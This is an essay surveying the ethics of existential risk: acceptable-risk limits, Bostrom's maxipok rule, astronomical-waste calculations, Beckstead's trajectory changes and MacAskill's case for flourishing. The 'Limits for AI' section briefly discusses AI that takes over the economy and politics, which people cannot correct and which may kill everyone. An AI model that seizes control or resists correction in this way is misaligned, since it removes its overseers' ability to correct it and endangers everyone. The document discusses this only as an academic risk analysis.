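A year later, in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) considered what to do when the estimates remain uncertain. They described the risk over the next thousand years by a lower and an upper probability, then asked which of six levels of response each pattern called for in terms of fairness, maintaining options and having no regrets. At the first level, society does nothing, and at the sixth it goes onto an extreme war footing and organizes whole economies around reducing the risk.

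The levels fill a gap in Tonn's earlier paper. If experts put the risk over a thousand years somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5, the whole range is far above the 10⁻²⁰ limit, as is almost any other range they might give. The limit would therefore almost always require action, but it could not be used to decide how much. That depends on how large the risk is and what society would have to give up, which are also the considerations in cost-benefit analysis.

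### When the analysis may be wrong

A regulator also has to know whether an activity meets the limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that probability. The full calculation is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

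Suppose a report estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The Dar analysis took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. Experts have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. An American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had expected at most 8, because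 they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The Brookhaven argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that collisions are harmless, because nobody would be left to observe the outcome if a collision had destroyed the planet. Their corrected bound was one in a trillion a year, lower than the old one but still a thousand times Kent's limit for people now alive.

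A low threshold is very hard to verify because the theory used to estimate the risk may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, an activity meets a limit of 10⁻²⁰ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody could be that confident about what happens when their own theory fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave in a talk about black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A figure that small is almost no guide to the actual risk, which depends on whether the physics behind it is right.

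Using several independent arguments lowers the chance of error, since all of them would have to fail. The analysis of black holes at CERN used three: black holes should evaporate; any that did not should keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test; and old stars show that stable ones would grow slowly. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail once in a billion cases. It would take seven such arguments to get below 10⁻²⁰, and arguments about one subject usually share some of their physics, so their flaws may not be independent.

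One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping the pencil and not dropping it seem equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. That reply does not extend to a new kind of experiment, where people can describe a mechanism even if they think it very unlikely.

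### Limits for AI

AI developers and governments face the same question and have no accepted figure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) separates risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. It traces the idea to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of calculating risks as probabilities, and argues that current AI safety frameworks do not adequately answer "How safe is safe enough?"

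*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates some conditions under which AI that takes over the economy and politics would still be worth having. In one case, there is a 0.003 percent chance that the AI kills everyone at once. The takeover is then worthwhile only if the chance that people cannot correct the AI and it kills everyone 50 years later is below 1.2 percent. In another case, extinction is certain, and the takeover is worthwhile only if extinction comes at least 196 years later.

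These limits are quadrillions of times looser than Tonn's because later generations count for very little in them. Bostrom's simplest model for people alive today allows an even higher risk, up to 97 percent. On the total view, the second case would be a disaster because the whole future after 196 years would be lost.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a general rule that the worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Critics say that such a rule could prohibit almost anything, because anyone can claim that a harm would be enormous. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If those estimates are right, the exact limit hardly matters, because even a 1 percent chance exceeds every limit in the table. This answer does not defend the rule for colliders, where the probabilities are tiny.

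### What limits and expected values leave out

Under a fixed limit on acceptable risk, a reduction that stops short of the limit doesn't count as a success. If a government halved a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 percent, the remaining risk would still be 100 quadrillion times what Tonn allows, so the government would still fail to meet his standard. Judged by expected value, the reduction would be one of the best things any government had ever done. A limit also gives no reason to remove a small risk that already falls below it, even when doing so would cost almost nothing.

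Limits on acceptable risk also leave out benefits. Kent accepted part of this criticism, since the collider might lead to discoveries that save many lives. But the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, and he pointed out that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible.

Expected value does not account for who bears a risk or whether they agreed to it. If a discovery would save 121 lives on average, an experiment with 120 expected deaths would be allowed under a rule that only adds up expected lives, even if the people at risk were not the ones who would gain. A limit on acceptable risk protects those people.

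The British rules for nuclear waste use both approaches. The yearly risk to the people most exposed must always stay below 1 in 100,000, and operators must keep looking for ways to reduce it until it falls below 1 in a million. A similar rule for extinction would forbid any new activity above a fixed ceiling and use cost-effectiveness to decide how far to reduce the risk below it. The ceiling would have to be checkable, which rules out 10⁻²⁰. The rule would not need to settle how to count future people, because nobody has shown that the Brookhaven collider meets even Kent's limit for people now alive.

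## The maxipok rule, 2013

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in February 2013, proposes the maxipok rule, which gives credit for every reduction in risk. A fixed limit gives no credit for even a large reduction if the risk stays above the limit. The paper also brings together most of the arguments that others had made separately. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison, cites Posner, Matheny and Weitzman on how much even a small chance of catastrophe can matter, and repeats Ord and colleagues' point that a reassuring safety analysis may be wrong.

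A December 2011 draft was titled *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*. The published title is milder, but according to the paper's summary for policymakers, there is a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good.

### The rule and its limits

The name maxipok comes from "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed the rule in almost the same words in 2002, but for moral action in general. The 2013 version covers only people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. In both papers he calls it at best a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He still favors it because he thinks unselfish effort is too scarce to spread over projects that feel good but achieve little.

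Bostrom writes that choosing rightly comes down to following maxipok "given certain assumptions", and a short calculation shows what they are. Let *P* be the chance of an OK outcome, *G* the average value of the futures that follow one, and *B* the average value of the futures that follow an existential catastrophe. Then

expected value = *P* × *G* + (1 − *P*) × *B* = *B* + *P* × (*G* − *B*)

Maxipok is the rule of making the choice with the highest probability of an OK outcome, *P*. That choice also has the highest expected value if choices change only *P* and the expected value of an OK outcome, *G*, is greater than that of an outcome that is not OK, *B*. Maxipok can go wrong when a choice changes *G* or *B*. For example, it gives no credit for improving a future that is already OK, which Beckstead criticized in the same year.

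Maxipok also doesn't account for how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent but creates a 0.9 percent chance of a permanent tyranny in which almost everyone suffers terribly. The total chance of existential catastrophe falls to 1.9 percent, so maxipok favours the policy. But if the tyranny would be as bad as a good future would be good, the policy lowers expected value. Bostrom mentions that some conditions may be much worse than death but doesn't explore them.

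Maxipok gives very different advice from maximin, the similarly named rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can remove every chance of extinction. Bostrom's example is a change in the state of empty space that may have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, and maximin favours the action that would bring the most benefit if everyone were about to die. A government choosing between spending a billion dollars on asteroid defence and on a worldwide holiday should then choose the holiday. Bostrom concludes that under maximin everyone should start partying.

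Maximin goes wrong here because it ignores probabilities. Under maximin, cutting the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 1 percent would have no value, since extinction would still be possible.

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, but he still argued that an existential risk could justify force. In his 2002 paper he imagined that a laboratory had built a machine that could assemble almost anything atom by atom. Other people would soon use such machines to make self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere. If some countries refused controls and all persuasion failed, he wrote, other states would have to use force, and the danger would override the usual ban on violating sovereignty. In 2013 he also warned that governments might use speculative risks to excuse aggression or build oppressive security agencies, and that this might raise the total risk.

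### What a millionth of a percentage point is worth

Bostrom begins with his most cautious estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so an effort that lowers existential risk by that much saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, a hundred times a million.

The estimate rises if humanity leaves the Earth. Bostrom puts the radius of the reachable region at about 15 billion light years, and his figures for the matter in it imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. That comes to about 3 × 10³⁴ years of life, and he uses 10³⁴ as a lower bound. Ord's later count of reachable stars is at least thirty times higher.

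For minds that run on computers, Bostrom combines the same stars with the assumptions of his 2003 paper, 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind. This allows 3 × 10⁴⁴ minds at a time. If stars last five billion years on average, the total is 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ years of experience, which he rounds down to 10⁵⁴, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. (He also equates this with 10⁷¹ computer operations, which cannot be right. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, that many would support 10⁵⁴ seconds of experience, and 10⁵⁴ years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸.)

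| Future | Lives | Lives saved by cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point | Cut in risk worth as much as saving a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Biological humans among the stars | 10³² | 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²³ |
| Minds on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 10⁴³ |

Bostrom suggests that, on this reasoning, even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. The Earth-only estimate doesn't support this, because it values a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point at only 100 million lives. The claim requires an estimate that includes either space settlement or minds running on computers.

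Bostrom adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly change the total existential risk, up or down, by enough to outweigh the benefit to those people. On the Earth-only estimate, a change of more than 1 in 10 million would be enough, and saving an eighth of humanity could plausibly have that effect. However, nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall, so this argument alone is no reason to value ordinary aid less.

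### A slip of ten billion

Bostrom also calculated the gain on the assumption that the figure of 10⁵² lives has only a 1 percent chance of being correct. He supposed that the risk falls by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰. The gain is then

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom described this gain as worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, which understates his own result by a factor of ten billion.

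At least one reader noticed the discrepancy. In the EA Forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, the writer calculated 10³⁰ and asked what had gone wrong, and someone confirmed the calculation in a reply. Another reader wondered whether Bostrom had meant the old British billion (a million million). In that case the gain would be 10²⁴ lives and his description of it would equal 10²⁶, so the two would still disagree.

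Other writers have repeated the claim without correcting it. The journalist Dylan Matthews used it in a Vox critique of effective altruism, which Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes at length. Matthews also changed the multiple to a difference, writing that the effort would save 100 billion more lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people. The post disputes his scepticism about tiny probabilities but not the arithmetic. The correction matters little to that dispute, because anyone who distrusts the product of a tiny probability and an enormous number will distrust 10²⁰ as much as 10³⁰.

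### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Maxipok applies equally to extinction and Bostrom's other three classes of existential catastrophe: permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He considers all four comparably serious because each could destroy nearly all of the future's potential value.

Whether permanent stagnation is about as bad as extinction depends on how many lives the future could hold. Suppose a billion people live well on Earth for a billion years but never develop advanced technology, so that 10¹⁶ people get to live. If 10⁵² lives were possible, the loss is practically as great as in extinction. The Earth-only estimate is also 10¹⁶ lives, so by that estimate nothing is lost. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle space or run minds on computers should therefore consider extinction far worse than this kind of stagnation.

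The wider definition also rules out some ways of preventing extinction. Bostrom thinks certain future dangers might require governments to monitor every significant group or individual. He warns in a footnote that worldwide monitoring could lead to existential catastrophe if a repressive regime used it to stay in power permanently. Under maxipok, such a policy is justified only if it reduces existential risk overall.

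Bostrom thinks people today can do nothing about subsequent ruination, meaning disasters that strike after technological maturity, except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. He expects the chance of such disasters to be low, because a disaster on one planet could not kill people on others, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. If he is wrong, reducing other existential risks today is worth less, because there is less future to save.

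### Reasons that do not depend on counting lives

All these estimates assume that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live or whether they already exist. Bostrom also offers arguments for readers who reject these assumptions.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed basing ethics in this area on "a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the search for a more just society, for knowledge and for artistic achievement, as well as particular cultural traditions and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thinks people owe it some loyalty, and that even beings from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically limit the project, so Bostrom infers that Adams's view gives a strong reason to prevent one.

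Adams also values continuity. He compares human history to a single life, whose shape matters as well as the quality of each moment. On this view, a new species that evolved after humanity's extinction could not fully make up for the loss, even if its members lived equally well. Like Frick's idea that humanity has final value, Adams's view gives a reason to prevent extinction but does not support the figures in the table.

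Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty, as custodians, to safely pass on the civilization they inherited from their ancestors. This duty does not depend on whether people who are never born lose anything. It is less clear what the duty requires when protecting the inheritance would take great sacrifices, or how it could bind the last generation, which will have nobody to pass anything on to.

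Bostrom also makes a democratic argument that most people alive today would come to support reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, even if nobody spoke for future generations. The short training that Coleman and colleagues tested did not have this effect, but it involved far less deliberation than he has in mind.

Bostrom concedes that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad an existential catastrophe would be and how much priority to give to preventing it. His arguments from different moral views show that people who hold those views have some reason to reduce existential risk. They do not establish maxipok's stronger claim that reducing it should come before almost everything else.

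### Surviving while unsure what is valuable

The argument from option value applies to people who are unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom thinks people may be deeply confused about what makes a future good. If so, they have reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on the answer, and extinction would destroy that ability.

Someone might think humanity's future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and count extinction now as 0. If humanity survives, learns which is true, and peacefully ends its own existence if the answer is −100, the expected value of survival is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If people would carry on regardless, the expected value is 0. The option of deciding later is therefore valuable only if future people discover the answer and act on it. Accordingly, Bostrom's conditions are that humanity gain knowledge and judgment, the ability to cooperate,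 and technology, without corrupting its values. In a footnote he adds that humanity should ideally also have the means to end itself, in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favours doing so.

This argument does not persuade someone who is certain that creating happy people adds no value, because she thinks she already has the answer. Most people are less certain about population ethics. The argument also gives them a reason to prevent permanent tyranny, because people living under it could not change course in response to what they learn. Bostrom illustrates the danger of choosing too early with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that only seems best at the time.

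### The rocket in midair

Because of uncertainty about values, Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a state it could maintain for some time. He compares humanity's position to that of a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or drift in space for a long time, but in midair it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Using just enough fuel to hover would keep it up longer, but it would still crash. The best policy is to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity.

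Bostrom does not conclude that humanity should develop every technology as fast as possible, because if people keep inventing things, they may eventually invent an easy way to cause enormous destruction that nobody can defend against. Nuclear weapons could have been like this, but they need material that is rare and expensive to make. Technology could therefore be fatal if it arrives before humanity has enough insight and cooperation. In 2002 he had called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

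The rocket analogy is convincing only if humanity cannot stay where it is. Someone who thinks a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years would say that humanity is still on the launch pad. Bostrom replies that the longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay within the narrow range between bare survival and maturity. The analogy is also imperfect because a rocket engineer can calculate how much fuel to burn, while Bostrom admits that nobody knows how to minimize existential risk.

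### Why so few people worked on it

Bostrom argued that preventing existential catastrophe was very valuable, yet few people were trying to do it. Part of his explanation dates from 2002. Nobody has witnessed such a catastrophe, so people's fear may not match the danger, and they cannot learn from one by trial and error. He also pointed out that existential safety is a global public good, because it protects everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. According to economic theory, markets supply too little of such goods.

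In 2013 Nick Bostrom added that most of the people who would benefit from existential risk reduction have not been born. Even a world government acting for everyone alive would gain only a small part of the total benefit. On his estimate of future lives on Earth alone, today's eight billion people are less than one millionth of those with something at stake. Later generations would gladly pay for more protection, but they cannot.

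This better explains why countries spend too little on safety than why they would pass up very good projects. The United States has about 340 million people, and its agencies value a life at about $9 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth about $3 billion to Americans, even if they cared about nobody else.

Bostrom gives other possible reasons why existential risk is neglected. He thinks people's moral feelings do not keep up with the scale of a disaster, especially when the numbers are very large. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people who would never hurt a child may respond to the idea of extinction by wondering whether the species deserves to survive. Research on existential risk also crosses academic disciplines and does not fit their usual methods, so new money may go to smaller risks that are easier to study. Controlling a dangerous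 technology may require every country's cooperation, since one country could undo the agreement by defecting.

To show how little attention academics paid to the subject, Bostrom counted the papers that the academic database Scopus returned in August 2012 for "human extinction", "dung beetle", "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, puts the results at 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called a similar comparison by Bostrom "wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will study any subject that exists. That objection doesn't address Bostrom's complaint, which was about proportions.

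A more serious problem is that a search for one phrase misses most of the relevant work. Papers on nuclear winter, asteroids or pandemics may not contain the phrase "human extinction", and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a great deal of research covers individual dangers. In 2012, little work compared these dangers with one another or examined how important it was to prevent them.

### How much of the explanation holds in 2026

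The count of papers is now the most outdated part of Bostrom's paper. In February 2019, Google Scholar listed 940 works since 2018 that mentioned human extinction, existential risk or global catastrophic risk. Works that mentioned dung beetles still outnumbered them, at 1,830, but only by about two to one. The field has since grown large enough for Beard and Hobson (2024) to collect its research in one volume, *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The works that cite Bostrom's paper in RePEc, a database of economics papers, include studies of asteroid risk and population policy.

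The public-good explanation holds as well as it did in 2013, because future generations still cannot pay for their own protection. The asteroid surveys are also consistent with it, since Bostrom had noted that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids by itself, and the United States has done much of the searching without waiting for a treaty. The surveys are little guide to dangers that need worldwide agreement.

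The evidence on insensitivity to scale is mixed. Experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that many people overlook how much extinction would destroy. But the low priority that Coleman and colleagues found in 2026 may instead be because people care more about health care, poverty and schools.

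## Other ways to improve the long-term future, 2013 to 2026

In 2013, the year Bostrom restated maxipok, Beckstead objected that the rule overlooks small, permanent improvements to the future, which might be worth as much as small cuts in the chance of losing it. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) claims that what matters most is the general path along which humanity's descendants will develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He considers only how good the consequences would be, and leaves aside what people owe each other. He is not highly confident in the thesis, but thinks that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

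His estimate of the stakes does not need the total view. He divides history into periods of, say, a hundred years. He assumes that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, and that its value does not depend on when it comes or on what happens in other periods. He gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is therefore at least

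1% × 1% × 100 trillion = 10 billion years

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 years of civilization, a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well. But by the same arithmetic, making every later century one millionth better would also be worth about 10,000 years, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Three kinds of benefit

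Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child has a better life, and her parents have more free time. Beckstead calls these *proximate benefits*. The child may also become a more productive worker, so that her country's economy grows slightly faster and some inventions arrive slightly sooner. This is a case of *speeding up development*. A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in how the long-term future unfolds. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be the extreme case, and the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

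A change is a speed-up rather than a trajectory change if the same thing would have happened later anyway. Thomas Edison mostly sped up the arrival of the light bulb, because somebody else would have invented it if he had not. By contrast, the US Constitution was written by a particular group of men and could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change. The QWERTY keyboard suited early typewriters, and so many people learned to use it that switching to a better layout would now be more trouble than it is worth.

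Future people can usually solve their own problems, so Beckstead has to explain why they would leave a bad trajectory uncorrected. Their values may have changed so that they no longer see a problem, or some standard may have become so entrenched that it is impractical to replace. His historical examples show that such things happen, but not that the effects can last for millions of years, since the oldest example, the rise of Christianity, goes back only about two thousand years.

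### The step Beckstead doubts

In a post published in the same month as the dissertation, Beckstead set out Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk, which he called the astronomical waste argument, in six steps:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
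4. Some of the things people can do would reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead doubts step 5. Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up development and with helping people now, but not with other trajectory changes. Preventing extinction would certainly do more good than changing a social norm in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But which of them to work on also depends on how many people are already working on each and how much additional effort would achieve.

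Beckstead therefore replaces "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the last three steps. The new conclusion is that the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions change that trajectory. Since preventing an existential catastrophe is one way of changing it, anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should accept this one too. Beckstead admits that his version is less focused.

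### Broad and targeted efforts

The change affects which kinds of projects look promising. Targeted projects aim at one specific result, such as deflecting an asteroid. Broad ones, such as improving education, science or political institutions, aim to leave later generations better able to deal with whatever comes.

An analyst can list the largest existential risks and study ways to reduce each of them. Small trajectory changes are much harder to list. Nobody could have predicted the influence of Jesus's life. Everyone could see that the framing of the US Constitution was important, but it would still have been hard to predict which clauses would do the most good over centuries. Beckstead thinks that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should rely on specific predictions about it, which favours broad efforts.

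Beckstead still leaves the question open. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, and it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. Broad plans depend on assumptions about how ordinary good works affect the distant future, which are also untested. He gives an example in the dissertation of how much such assumptions can matter. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a war between major nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that the nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity got through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of extinction might fall by a hundredth, or one in a hundred million. With 10 billion years at stake, one year of faster development would be worth about a hundred years of civilization. He accepts that an equally good calculation could show a loss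 of a hundred years.

Despite this uncertainty, he drew some uncomfortable conclusions. He thought saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. He also came to regard reducing suffering on factory farms as much less important relative to other causes, because he believed it would do little to shape the far future. Both conclusions depend on guesses about long-run effects, which he says no one has seriously investigated.

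### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent his argument to Bostrom before publishing it and included the reply below the post. Bostrom first objected that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". A useful principle has to make assumptions about the world that could be wrong.

He then pointed out that many trajectory changes, such as being stuck forever in a radically worse state, already count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok also does not favour targeted projects. Someone who thinks that better schools would reduce existential risk more than asteroid defence would can follow maxipok by funding schools.

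Bostrom added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many roughly equally likely futures lie at every point in between, people need "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction either happens or does not, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible path over time. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and so might their effects on the long-term outcome.

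Beckstead agreed that this was the central question. He thought people could not rely on the astronomical waste argument alone to put existential risk first unless they were highly confident that good civilizations converge on the best outcome.

### Faster, better and longer futures

In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve, which makes it possible to compare these changes. This area is the future's average value per year multiplied by its length. The model assumes that value adds up over time but leaves open what makes a year valuable. Ord names four simplified ways to change the curve. An *advancement* brings all later progress forward by a fixed time, and a *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster. A *gain* adds the same amount of value to every year, and an *enhancement* raises every year's value by the same proportion.

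In the invented example below, humanity has a million years left, and the average year and the last year are each worth a thousand years like the present. The figures show the value of each change, in years like the present.

| Change | Million-year future | Each year ten times better | Ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, same end date | 999 | 9,999 | 999 |
| Speed-up of one millionth, with the end coming sooner to match | −1,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
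| Humanity lasts one more year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain of a thousandth of a present year, every year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of one millionth | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk of extinction now falls by one in a million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An advancement becomes more valuable if the future is better, and a gain becomes more valuable if the future is longer. Enhancements and cuts in extinction risk become more valuable in both cases, so no fact about the size of the future can favour one over the other. This supports Beckstead's doubt about step 5. A one-in-a-million cut in risk and a one-in-a-million enhancement are worth the same here, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to bring about. (If humanity might die out anyway, the enhancement is worth slightly less, because it pays off only if people survive.)

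### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks that far more value is at stake in improving the future than in securing it. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) introduces his essay series Better Futures. He treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by flourishing. Surviving here means avoiding anything that soon leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the share of the best feasible future's value that humanity would achieve if it survived.

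In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect 10 percent of the best feasible value, so its overall expectation is 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. The loss from failing to flourish is therefore 36 times as large as the loss from failing to survive.

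With this formula, flourishing is the larger problem whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the share of value that survivors would achieve. An estimate by Ord implies an 84 percent chance of surviving this century. On that estimate, flourishing is the larger problem unless survivors would achieve more than 84 percent of the possible value. MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. It also matters less to people who think any peaceful and prosperous world would be nearly as good as possible.

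He believes that flourishing is also more neglected than survival, because almost everyone wants to survive. He estimates that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, whereas few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He infers that existential risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal, citing people who spend more on their local sports team than on research into aging.

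A large problem may still be hard to do anything about, and MacAskill thinks this is where his argument is most likely to fail. Ben West, another commenter, gave the example of legal rights for digital minds. These rights might protect vast numbers of digital minds from harm, but the minds could soon outnumber people so heavily that humans lost control of their own future. West thought preventing extinction was often one of the safest bets for anyone who wants a flourishing future.

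### A world government that costs 5 percent

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turn Bostrom's condition into a precise claim and then reject it. They compare each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. As in the earlier formula for maxipok, *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *G* the average value of the futures that avoid it, with a 0 for the baseline and a 1 for the action. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action adds

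(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *G*₀ + *P*₁ × (*G*₁ − *G*₀)

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, the value of changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's *trajectory impact*, the value of changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If the future without the government is worth 100, the sum is

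(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

If the future would otherwise be worth 100, a government that removed a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe but made the future 5 percent less valuable would lower expected value from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4 percent. Maxipok still recommends the government, though it would be worth having only if the risk it removed were greater than 5 percent. A defender of maxipok could reply that such a government might well become a permanent tyranny, a risk maxipok would count. That is a good reason to distrust the government, but it doesn't remove the 5 percent loss, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

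### Whether futures divide into two groups

Cases like this would hardly matter if nearly all futures were either very good or almost worthless and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and examine three ways to defend it.

Bostrom suggests that good civilizations approach the best path, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilization good enough to reach 1 percent of the possible value would be drawn towards, say, 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls the world might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it because he does not want to change his mind.

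One economic argument for convergence is that most selfish wants are easy to satisfy, while a wish to do good can absorb any amount of money. Even someone with a faint moral concern would therefore devote most of a cosmic fortune to it. But some selfish wants have no limit either. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies, and if many people each want to be the richest, none of them will ever have enough. People with moral aims could also be mistaken about what is good and fill the universe with temples to their god.

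*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on LessWrong, accepts more of the convergence argument but still finds maxipok incomplete. A great future would take a long series of correct decisions, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. It would therefore come from a process that reliably makes good decisions, and such a process would get almost everything right. Besides avoiding catastrophe, the post aims to make it more likely that the world ends up under "good reflective governance". Because nobody yet knows what that requires, it recommends encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation over committing to a particular design. This aim fits within maxipok more easily than a 5 percent improvement does, because Bostrom would already call missing the great futures forever an existential catastrophe if it lost nearly all the possible value.

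Value might also have an upper limit that is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of this world for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If this world is close to the best possible, most decent futures are too, and survival is nearly all that matters.

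They raise several problems with the idea of a ceiling on value. The ceiling has to be low enough for most futures to come near it, but not so low that humanity is near it already. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, the importance of present choices would depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have lived, which seems absurd. And if a great deal of value already exists elsewhere, anything humans add is a tiny step along the curve. The curve is almost straight over so short a distance, so someone who believes in a ceiling should act much like someone who does not.

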